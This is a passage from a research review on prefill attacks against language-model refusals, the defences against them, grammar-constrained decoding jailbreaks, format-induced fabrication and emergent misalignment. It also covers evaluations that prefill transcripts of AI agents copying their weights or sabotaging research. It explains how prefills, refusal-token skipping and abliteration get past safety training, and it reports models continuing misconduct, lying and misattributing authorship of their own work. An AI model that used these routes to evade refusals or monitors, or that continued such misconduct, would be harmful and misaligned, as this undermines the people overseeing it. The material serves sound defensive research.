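A model that complies after a prefill may have failed to recognise the request as harmful, or recognised the harm and continued anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested which of these happens in small open models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

Kwon trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that the model complied with after the prefill, and 0.055 to benign requests. A prefill can't change these scores, because the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. The model therefore complied even though its activations clearly marked the requests as harmful.

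Three other small models showed the same pattern. Refusals also fell from 98% to 24% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model.

To find out where refusal breaks down, Kwon took the pattern of activations that separates harmful requests from benign ones and added it at different positions in the reply:

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Share of replies that refused |
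|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Start of the new text only | 9% |
| First half of the reply | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole reply | 41% |

The first half consists of the prefill and about seven new tokens. Adding the signal to the new tokens alone restored at most 3% of refusals, so the signal matters most at the prefill's positions. Longer and more committal prefills were harder to reverse. At the same signal strength, refusals returned in 86% of cases after a very short prefill and in at most 12% after a long one.

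Part of the recovery comes from disturbing the model, not from the harm signal itself. In the main test, the harm signal restored 48% of refusals, while random patterns of the same size restored an average of 14%. In a more drastic test, replacing all the activations at the start of the reply with an average from harmful requests restored every refusal, but so did using an average from benign requests. Disrupting the prefill's influence seems to be enough to make this model refuse again.

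Kwon got a clearer result by calculating the difference between the model's activations during a normal refusal and during compliance after a prefill. Adding this difference to the activations during the first half of the reply restored 74% of refusals on requests not used in the calculation. A random change of the same size restored none. Refusals of benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%, so the change didn't just make the model refuse everything.

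### The same dependence in a model without safety training

A prefill could weaken refusals by switching off a safety mechanism, or simply by giving the model a text to continue. To compare these explanations, Kwon blocked attention from the first few new tokens to the prefill in both a chat model and its base version. As a control, Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

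| Model | Harmful content after a prefill | Attention to prefill blocked | Attention to other text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat version | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base version | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models have no safety training for a prefill to override, yet they depend on the prefill in the same way. This suggests the dependence comes from ordinary continuation, the process behind the forced "Yes" in the earlier example. Safety training mainly affects what the model does once the prefill's influence weakens. The chat model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did.

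Blocking attention restored the small chat model's refusal rate to only 24%, so the prefill must also act through other routes. The test leaves one gap, because the model predicts the first new token from the last prefill token, before the block takes effect. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention reduced harmful content but didn't clearly restore refusals. Kwon worked alone and ran the full set of experiments on two models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Much larger models, with heavier safety training, may behave differently.

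### The refusal signal fades during the prefill

Kwon's classifier reads the prompt, which the prefill can't change. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked signals of refusal and harmfulness through the prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in the middle of the network affect the words the model will produce later. They built the refusal signal from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness signal from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They measured both in standard deviations from the average for benign requests and replies.

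The refusal and harmfulness signals both weakened over the course of the prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to the benign average, while the harmfulness signal was still above the benign average and stayed detectable in the newly generated text. When a prefill failed to produce a harmful reply, the refusal signal was stronger during generation.

This fits Kwon's finding, since a fixed signal at the prompt can coexist with fading signals in the reply. But the reading for harm depends partly on which words are at the position being measured, which is a reason for caution about the fading. At the start of the reply, the reading fell from 2.80 without a prefill to 0.22 with one, but in one of Kwon's controls, a harmless opening on an unrelated subject lowered it even further, to −0.82. Comparing each reading with those from benign replies, as Yang and colleagues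 do, reduces this problem but may not remove it. Their stronger evidence is that restoring the refusal signal also restores refusals.

### Training on refusals that start mid-reply

The most direct remedy is to give the model the practice that ordinary training leaves out. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then by a refusal. The harmful beginning was between 1 and 100 tokens long in half of the training steps and absent in the other half. The model learned only from the refusal, so the training raised:

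p(refusal | x, first k tokens of a harmful answer)

They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers so that it wouldn't start refusing those. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful replies:

| Length of prefill | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

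The cost was small. In a comparison of general helpfulness against an older model, the share of wins fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

All of these prefills fall within the range the training covered. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer ones and found that protection declined steadily with length. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, models with this kind of training refused about 40% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as strongly trained against such failures, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The researchers detected refusals by looking for set phrases in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed later or unusually worded ones. Even so, training on longer examples may only move the point at which refusals fail.

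Other training methods also affect later parts of the reply. Bach and colleagues turned their penalty on tokens the base model favours into a training method, which reduced harmful replies after a prefill from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on examples of mid-reply refusals gave a rate of 0.8% in the same test, so the more elaborate method was only slightly better there.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies, on average across three models. Predicting one token at a time therefore doesn't make shallow safety training unavoidable. But the measurement stopped at token 128, so it doesn't cover prefills as long as the 500 tokens Zhang and colleagues used.

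### Lowering the rank of harmful tokens

Training a model to refuse partway through a reply can make refusal very likely but still leave a harmful continuation ranked just below it. Suppose that after a prefill, the model gives refusal tokens a combined probability of 99% and gives a token that begins a harmful continuation 0.2%. Ordinary sampling would choose the harmful token about once in 500 attempts. But it might still be the third most likely token, and someone who controls the decoder can skip the refusal tokens, much as an output grammar can exclude them.

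*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that this weakness can be exploited in practice in models with mid-reply training. It proposes training a model to match the intended distribution's ranking of tokens as well as their probabilities. After a harmful prefill, the intended continuation is a refusal, so harmful tokens should rank no higher than other unsuitable ones.

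The method, PRESTO, does this by limiting how much attention the model pays to the harmful prefill. Kwon blocked the same attention without retraining the model, which also reduced harmful content. Across three open models, PRESTO improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how harmful replies are, by a factor of up to 4.7 when an attacker picked lower-ranked tokens. That factor is the best case and doesn't measure how much harmful content remained. PRESTO also can't stop someone who has the model's weights from retraining it.

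### Training against many openings

A model that learns to refuse after one opening may fail to refuse after another. Kwon tried six openings, and the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to between 0% and 37%, depending on the wording. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model to refuse after a compliant opening that is newly drawn for each harmful request at every training step.

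This is one of four terms in their training objective. INSEP mainly defends against abliteration, in which an attacker compares average activations for harmful and benign requests to find the activation pattern most closely tied to refusal, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce it. INSEP makes the two groups overlap along that pattern, so the comparison is less useful for finding it. The other two terms preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to benign requests.

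INSEP had the best average score of seven defences across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The score combines several measures of quality and safety, and four of the five attacks tested edit the model's weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the varied openings. A pool of short openings may also do little to prepare a model for long partial answers, against which mid-reply training lost much of its effect.

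### Restoring refusal during generation

Zhang and colleagues found a way to restore refusals without training. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, their software copies the unfinished reply and ends the copy with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the original continue.

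With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. This is probably because models learn to refuse immediately after this marker, so adding it again returns them to the position that safety training covers best. Similarly, in the self-correction results in the previous section, models corrected an error far more often when a new turn began after it.

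Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the activations at the added marker, and it separated harmful replies from benign ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. A classifier that read the latest word of the reply did much worse. Information about harm is therefore still available deep in a reply, but it is easier to read at some positions.

J-Anchor works on the activations directly, in three steps:

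1. It reads the refusal and harmfulness signals at the start of the assistant's turn, before the prefill.
2. If neither is clearly above the benign average, it leaves the reply alone.
3. Otherwise, it sets a target for the refusal signal and tops the signal up whenever it falls too low during the prefill or the new text.

With r and m as the refusal and harmfulness signals before the prefill, and ρ as a fixed strength:

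target = ρ × max(r, m)

correction = max(0, target − current refusal signal)

Suppose r is 1, m is 2 and ρ is 3. The target is then 6 standard deviations above the benign average, so if the refusal signal has dropped to 2.5, J-Anchor raises it by 3.5. The actual method does this separately for several components of the refusal signal in many layers.

Yang and colleagues compared the two methods using 313 harmful requests, each with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer as a prefill. The table shows how often the new text was harmful:

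| Model | No defence | Added marker | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 11.5% |

Both methods stopped most attacks, but the added marker seemed to cause more unnecessary refusals. On 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, models with the added marker refused 26% to 48%, compared with 6% to 16% with J-Anchor and 4% to 12% with no defence. The size of this difference is uncertain because, for the added marker, the researchers counted refusals using a broader list of phrases on harmless requests than on harmful ones. A different judge put the marker's refusal rate on the harmless requests at only 12% to 20%.

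J-Anchor's second step keeps the model usable for ordinary tasks. When Yang and colleagues removed it, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on competition maths fell from 87% to 43%. When they left the harmfulness signal out of the target, the rate of harmful replies after a long prefill rose from at most 1% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the benchmark.

They also tested whether random changes would restore refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, 80.5% of the long prefills still succeeded after random changes, so the direction of the change mattered. In Gemma 4, random changes reduced the figure to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. As in Kwon's experiments, some models refuse again once anything breaks the prefill's influence.

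J-Anchor fails mostly when its second step misses a harmful request. In one test, another model led Qwen3.5-4B towards a harmful request over several turns and then added a long prefill. J-Anchor switched on in 84 of 100 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. Of the 16 where it never switched on, 13 ended in a harmful reply. The attacks with optimised prompts were designed against the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about J-Anchor might do better.

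These defences work only if whoever runs the model applies them. A company can do so on its own servers, but someone who downloads the model can switch them off.

### Monitors that read the prompt

A prefill changes the reply, so it can't affect a monitor that checks the prompt before the model replies. Kwon's classifier flagged every harmful request in the main test and none of the ordinary benign ones. Commercial services already check prompts with separate classifiers, and the experiments show why a prefill can't get around this check.

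That perfect score came from harmful requests worded like those in the training data, where the classifier's average output was 0.97. On harmful requests from another collection, the average was only 0.49. The classifier also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When Kwon trained it on a wider range of harmful requests, it caught more of them, but it also flagged 64% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

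Attackers can also disguise the request, which changes the monitor's input. The monitor would miss a harmful prefill that follows a harmless prompt, because the harmful content appears only in the reply. Defences may also interfere with each other. For example, INSEP deliberately makes harmful and benign requests harder to distinguish along one activation pattern, which could weaken a monitor that relies on that pattern.

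A classifier that checks the reply as well as the prompt avoids some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues tested two such classifiers, from Meta and IBM, on harmful answers of 500 tokens. Meta's classifier blocked 91% to 95% of them, and IBM's blocked 96% to almost 100%. But Meta's also blocked 13.2% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test. If a service runs the classifier only after a reply is finished, the user may already have seen the harmful text.

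### Withdrawing prefill from an API

A company that serves a model through an API, the interface developers' programs use to reach it, can refuse to accept prefills. Anthropic has done this since the Claude 4.6 models, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the same rule for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, partly because a prefill can return an error.

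These pages describe the change as a compatibility matter, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic made it for safety. The change does block the method Zhang and colleagues used to get Claude Sonnet 4 to continue harmful answers. It also takes a tool away from outside evaluators, though prefilling is less informative when a model detects it.

*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, describes a workaround for conversations that end with an assistant message. Agno's software adds a user message to the end, so the model starts a new turn instead of continuing the old one. This probably keeps much of the safety benefit, because the marker for the new turn comes after the inserted text, as in the method by Zhang and colleagues.

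Withdrawing prefill protects only the models that a company serves itself, and only through interfaces that enforce the rule, so open models remain exposed.

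## Can an output format rule out a refusal?

A mask can make a refusal impossible by blocking every output in which the model would refuse, while a format request can only make refusals less common. Even when a format includes a way to decline, many models rarely use it.

### Why better sampling doesn't bring the refusal back

Suppose a model, when asked for a harmful program, refuses in prose 98% of the time and writes code the other 2%, and that a quarter of that code is harmless, such as a program that only prints an apology. Suppose also that the developer's grammar allows only code.

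| Output | Model alone | Target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in prose | 98% | 0% |
| Harmful code | 1.5% | 75% |
| Harmless code | 0.5% | 25% |

Masking invalid tokens produces code every time. Its sampling bias may shift the split between harmful and harmless code away from 75 to 25, and a perfect sampler would restore that split. But neither method can produce a refusal in prose, because the target distribution contains only valid outputs, each 50 times as likely as it was without the format constraint.

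Rejection sampling would need 50 attempts on average to get one program, and it would discard the other 49, which would be refusals. A developer who read only the final outputs would see only compliance, and would have to read the discarded attempts to learn that the model almost always refuses. A low success rate alone doesn't show that the model is refusing, because a model that starts every program with a friendly sentence would also fail the grammar.

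Without the mask, the model could still refuse, even after a prefilled opening.

In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that output constraints can lead models to produce harmful content despite their safety training. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found the same for models limited to program code, and restored safety by training them to answer with harmless code.

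The table shows why such training can work. If the training changed the model's 2% of code to 0.2% harmful and 1.8% harmless, only 10% of the outputs in the target distribution would be harmful. The format would still exclude the refusal, but the output would usually be a harmless program.

### A refusal field needs its own probability

Another remedy is to allow a refusal inside the format, for example with a field that the model can set to "declined". Under the target distribution, the chance that the model uses it is:

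p(refusal in the format) / [p(refusal in the format) + p(answer in the format)]

Refusals in prose don't appear in this formula, so a strong tendency to refuse in prose doesn't raise the share of refusals among valid outputs. If the model refuses in prose 98% of the time, fills in an answer 1.9% of the time and uses the refusal field 0.1% of the time, only 5% of valid outputs will contain a refusal. If the developer explains the field in the prompt, and the model then uses it 60% of the time, refuses in prose 38% of the time and answers 2% of the time, the share rises to 60/62, or 97%. The mask is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the prompt.

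The position of the refusal field also matters. If it comes after the answer field, the model writes the answer before it can decline. Anthropic's service outputs required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema, so an optional refusal field would come after any required answer field. Developers can avoid this by making the refusal field required and putting it first.

### How companies handle refusals

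OpenAI and Anthropic both return safety refusals outside the developer's schema. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs says that a refusal may not follow the schema, so the response carries it in a separate field called `refusal`, which the developer's program has to check before it reads the answer. The model can therefore refuse even if the schema has no option for refusing.

Anthropic marks a refusal with a stop reason, a label that records why generation ended. It warns that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it. These arrangements solve the problem only on services that provide them. When someone runs an open model with an ordinary mask, the model has no such way to refuse outside the schema.

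Without a mask, refusals can show up as formatting failures. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a study of safety training data, researchers asked a model to label 200 prompts in a structured form. Eight of the outputs were invalid, and all eight were refusals or messages encouraging the person to seek help. They all came from a group of 22 prompts marked as harmful and related to self-harm, so the failure rate was 4% overall but 36% in that group.

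A mask would have produced labels for those eight prompts. That might have been better, since labelling a prompt about self-harm isn't the same as acting on it. But a developer who applied the same mask to a model that answers such prompts would lose the supportive messages.

### Required fields and invented answers

Exclusion also affects harmless questions. If a required field has no value for "unknown", a model that lacks the information can only invent an answer or break the format. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this with 13 models. In one task, the models described public reaction to a post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but the input didn't include the text of any reply. They answered in prose, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON whose required fields had no such option. The table shows how often seven of the models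 invented a reaction:

| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a format causing a model to invent a reaction. Usman concludes that the format causes this more generally, but eight of the nine open models invented a reaction at least 82% of the time even in prose. For most of them, the format could not have raised the rate much.

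These trials requested a format but didn't enforce it with a mask, so the models could still break it. Haiku did so in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A mask would have blocked those replies, so the low figures for required fields are weak evidence of what these two models would do under one.

Usman tested a mask on five open models. When the mask required every field, the models invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials, about the same as with the request alone. When it allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, they still invented a reaction every time. In 40 trials each, none of the five used "insufficient evidence" for the public's sentiment, although two used it a total of 12 times for how controversial the post was.

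Usman interprets this as models declining to use the option where it would mean giving up an answer. The refusal-field formula suggests, more simply, that the models gave "insufficient evidence" little probability in the fields that mattered, and a mask doesn't raise the probability of one allowed value relative to another.

Whether a model can decline also depends on the type of field. In a second task, GPT-5.5 read support tickets for calls without transcripts. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because the required field accepted only a fixed list of moods. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write that none was available. When the ticket included a transcript, all four models tested on this task filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just declining by default.

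Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer sentiment made no difference when the fields were required. With the same instruction, Phi-4, an open model, stopped inventing answers and left every field empty. The schema didn't allow empty fields, so a mask enforcing the schema would have undone the benefit of the instruction. Usman ran only ten trials per model in this part of the study.

OpenAI's service requires the model to include every field in the schema, and its guide warns developers that the model can make things up when the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide suggests allowing a field to be null (empty) when the information is optional, and telling the model in the prompt what to return when the input doesn't fit.

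Anthropic's advice on complex schemas could make it harder for a model to leave a field unanswered. To keep the grammar small, Anthropic recommends making fields required where possible, and it limits each request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. Adding "unknown" to a fixed list of text values doesn't count toward either limit.

### Forced choices

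Multiple-choice tests give more evidence that models often fail to abstain even when the output format allows it. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 maths questions and told nine models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases.

Some of these errors could come from models that couldn't solve the question anyway. Kim and Jung therefore separately analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. The models still chose a wrong option in 8.6% to 45.5% of these cases, with GPT-5 at 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 19.4%.

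The scoring gave four points for a correct option, took one away for a wrong one and gave nothing for abstaining. If a model thinks its choice has probability p of being right, choosing gains more than abstaining when:

4p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.2

An unsure model could therefore have a good reason to guess. Increasing the penalty from half a point to two points raised this threshold from 11% to 33% but barely changed how often the six models in that test chose a wrong option. The wording of the prompt mattered much more. On questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt only explained the penalty, and 9.1% when it also said there might be no valid option.

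Whether a model selects "none of the above" also depends on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models selected it in 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices, but in only 7% to 37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Models probably reject obviously irrelevant answers more easily than plausible ones.

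*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) measured answer probabilities in six models that answer questions about videos. Even when "none of the above" was correct, the models usually gave it a probability close to zero. Removing the correct answer also barely lowered their confidence in the option they chose. A mask that allowed only the listed letters would preserve the relative odds of those letters, so it would make the answers easier to read but wouldn't make the models better at indicating when no answer is correct.

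### Telling agents that they can stop

An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a task, can face a similar problem if its instructions only describe how to continue. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with unclear instructions and possible risks, such as granting someone access to a house. The study compared an ordinary prompt with one that mentioned the option to quit and one that also specified when the agent must quit.

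Mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. With the detailed instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, GPT-5 quit 12%, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

To quit, an agent wrote a "Final Answer" explaining why it was stopping. Agents could already do this under the ordinary prompt, which had them finish with a final answer, so the new prompts made quitting more likely without adding a new kind of output. But the detailed instructions also told agents to be careful, so more frequent quitting may not explain all of the gain in safety.

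### Code-like formats in misaligned models

A format request can also change a model's behaviour without making any answer harder to express. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or lying. They called this emergent misalignment. They also found that it was stronger when they tested the model in a coding context, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

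Dubiński and colleagues tested the format's effect in a follow-up. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them eight open-ended questions, 100 times each. In one version, the system prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string, which is text between quotation marks in a line of code.

When insecure code made up 90% of the training examples, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 25.0% of its answers in the Python format. For GPT-4.1, the rates were below 2.1% and 43.3%. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers in the Python format, so the format alone doesn't cause the misalignment.

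The experiment used no mask, and the format allowed any harmless answer, since any such answer fits between quotation marks. The request probably acted as a cue because it resembled the training examples, which also asked the model to complete code. Another experiment supports this explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, and some of the models' answers became misaligned when a question mentioned fishing or the sea. A mask that enforced the Python format would also allow harmless answers, but it could provide the same cue by forcing the model to begin with code.

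Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations nearly removed the effect in GPT-4o. The rate of misaligned answers in the Python format fell to 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate in ordinary answers.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. These tests repeated the original training on insecure code, so they don't measure how often a code-like format would bring out misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal.

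The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. They also found that a trained model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as more similar to the training data. This fits the idea that a format acts as a reminder, but it doesn't explain why rewriting insecure code as advice also reduced misalignment, since that should have made the training data more similar to ordinary questions.

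## Do tests that use prefilled text show how a model really behaves?

A test with prefilled text shows how a model continues that text, which may differ from how it would continue similar text it wrote itself. Some models can detect that text in their turn came from elsewhere, and others return to their usual behaviour without any sign that they detected it.

### Why evaluators write the misconduct themselves

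Serious misconduct is usually too rare to study by waiting for it. If a model tried to copy its own weights to an outside server in one run out of 10,000, an evaluator would need about a million runs to collect 100 examples. A prefill can start every run in the middle of such an attempt, so the evaluator can see whether the model continues.

A model that rarely tries to copy itself could still be dangerous if it doesn't stop once it has begun. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 generally continued such an attempt once it believed it had started one.

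Their own test used 500 artificial transcripts in which AI agents copy model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. They cut each transcript just before one of the later acts of misconduct and gave the tested model the part before the cut as its own history. The model then wrote one more message, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether that message continued the misconduct.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94% of the transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76% and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Most models told the user that something had gone wrong less than 10% of the time, though Claude Opus 4.5 did so 48% of the time, the highest rate.

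A high score could mean that a model returns to good conduct after a lapse, or that it recognised the earlier messages as someone else's and would behave worse after misconduct of its own. The researchers therefore asked each model afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 said it had not written them in 88% of the transcripts.

That answer was correct, but the test had no control for false alarms, because the researchers couldn't easily get the model to produce serious misconduct of its own for comparison. A fair score has to count both kinds of text:

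balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of inserted text disowned + share of own text claimed)

Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 94% if it would have claimed all of its own text, but 50%, no better than chance, if it would have disowned its own text at the same 88% rate. The second possibility is plausible because when Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on transcripts of software repairs, it disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

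### A test with harmless preferences

Wang and colleagues built their main test around trivial choices so they could include a control. A model might object to a harmful prefill because of the harm, without detecting that the text came from elsewhere, or it might detect only that a prefilled political opinion was out of character.

GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether to drink from a ceramic mug or a glass tumbler, in seven wordings each. For each of eight models, the researchers kept only the questions that the model answered the same way every time, which left between 346 and 673 per model. They then inserted a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer or an entire earlier reply that argued for or against the model's usual choice. In the main comparison, the tested model had written these insertions itself when told to argue for one side.

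The tests measured detection and resistance. A model detected the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it said that some of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. A model resisted if its final choice differed from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it commented on that text.

With inserted reasoning that opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted in 48.6% of cases. It never disowned an unaltered reply, so a balanced accuracy of 67.6% means that it detected about 35% of the insertions. Across all the models, kinds of insertion and directions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did only one of the two:

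| Inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

In one case, the inserted opening praised weekends in the city. Opus 4.5 finished the praise, then said it would lean toward the countryside, its usual choice. When asked afterwards, it said it had written the whole reply. An evaluator who measured only detection would have concluded that the model hadn't noticed the insertion, and might have assumed that the insertion had changed its choice.

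Resistance and detection also depend on different features of the text. Making the argument oppose the model's preference instead of supporting it multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. Having another model rephrase the same argument had little consistent effect on resistance, but it multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since its detection depended on the argument and not on the style.

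Resistance therefore seems to come more from a model's settled preferences than from recognizing that it didn't write the text. Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

A smaller test supports this, using 331 serious questions about matters such as seeking power, deceiving people and everyday morality. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in 86.8% of cases, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion was only 52.7%. Of 493 replies that resisted the insertion, essentially none disowned it. When the model objected openly, it criticised the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. A model can therefore do well on a test of harmful behaviour without being able to identify the text as inserted.

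### What gives an insertion away

Opus 4.5 doesn't accept prefills in its hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, after a thinking tag. When they let the model explain its verdicts, it cited odd structure, mainly this tag, in 97% of the cases where it detected inserted reasoning. But the unaltered replies printed for comparison contain the same tag, and the model classified replies of that kind as its own. So although the tag probably contributed, the explanations may not describe how the model reached its verdicts.

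Longer transcripts contain more accidental clues about who wrote them. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 transcripts of software repairs, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, asked models which ones they had written, and found two confounds.

The first was a hidden tag, an encoded identifier that the testing software sometimes added to the end of each saved GPT-5.2 message when reloading it. People reading the transcript in the software's viewer couldn't see the tag, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing them changed its answers by 24 percentage points on the chats and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on the software repairs.

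The second was success, as Gemini and GPT-5.2 models were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found and fixed a bug, but Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it remembered "the whole thinking process". A model with this tendency would tend to deny that failed work, and perhaps misconduct too, was its own, whether or not it was.

The wording of the question also affects detection. On software repairs, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy was 80.0% when the question mentioned that someone might have inserted the messages and 53.7% when it didn't. In the preference test, letting the model reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning to 96%. The 67.6% is therefore a conservative estimate of what the model can detect when asked.

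Models seldom mention inserted text unless asked about it. The researchers replaced one of the assistant's replies in existing conversations and showed the edited conversations to 14 models. When asked, several could tell the original replies from the replacements. But when the models were told just to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement, and they did so rarely. If a model doesn't mention inserted text, an evaluator therefore can't conclude that it would fail to recognise it.

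### Asking a model whether it meant its reply

A model's answer about whether it meant to write a prefilled word depends partly on what it had been about to write. In the forced-word experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 was less likely to call the word an accident if researchers had injected the word's activation pattern before the reply. Experimenters can therefore fake the signs of intention that the model seems to rely on.

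Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, let it answer freely, and then replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a question about haggis. The model then reported that someone had prefilled its answer. The swap produced this false report for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point where they made it.

The reverse also worked. When the model had a real prefill about haggis, swapping in the activations for the haggis question made it stop reporting the prefill. The test covered five subjects in which the model reliably noticed short prefills. Before the swap, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 56% and 99%. It fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth.

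Making the swap after the reply was complete, just before the model gave its verdict, still changed the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its intention with the text only when it has to give a verdict. The activations that track surprise, which help to explain why models have lower entropy on their own text, did not contribute to the verdict. A model could therefore respond differently to foreign text while writing and still say afterwards that nothing was wrong.

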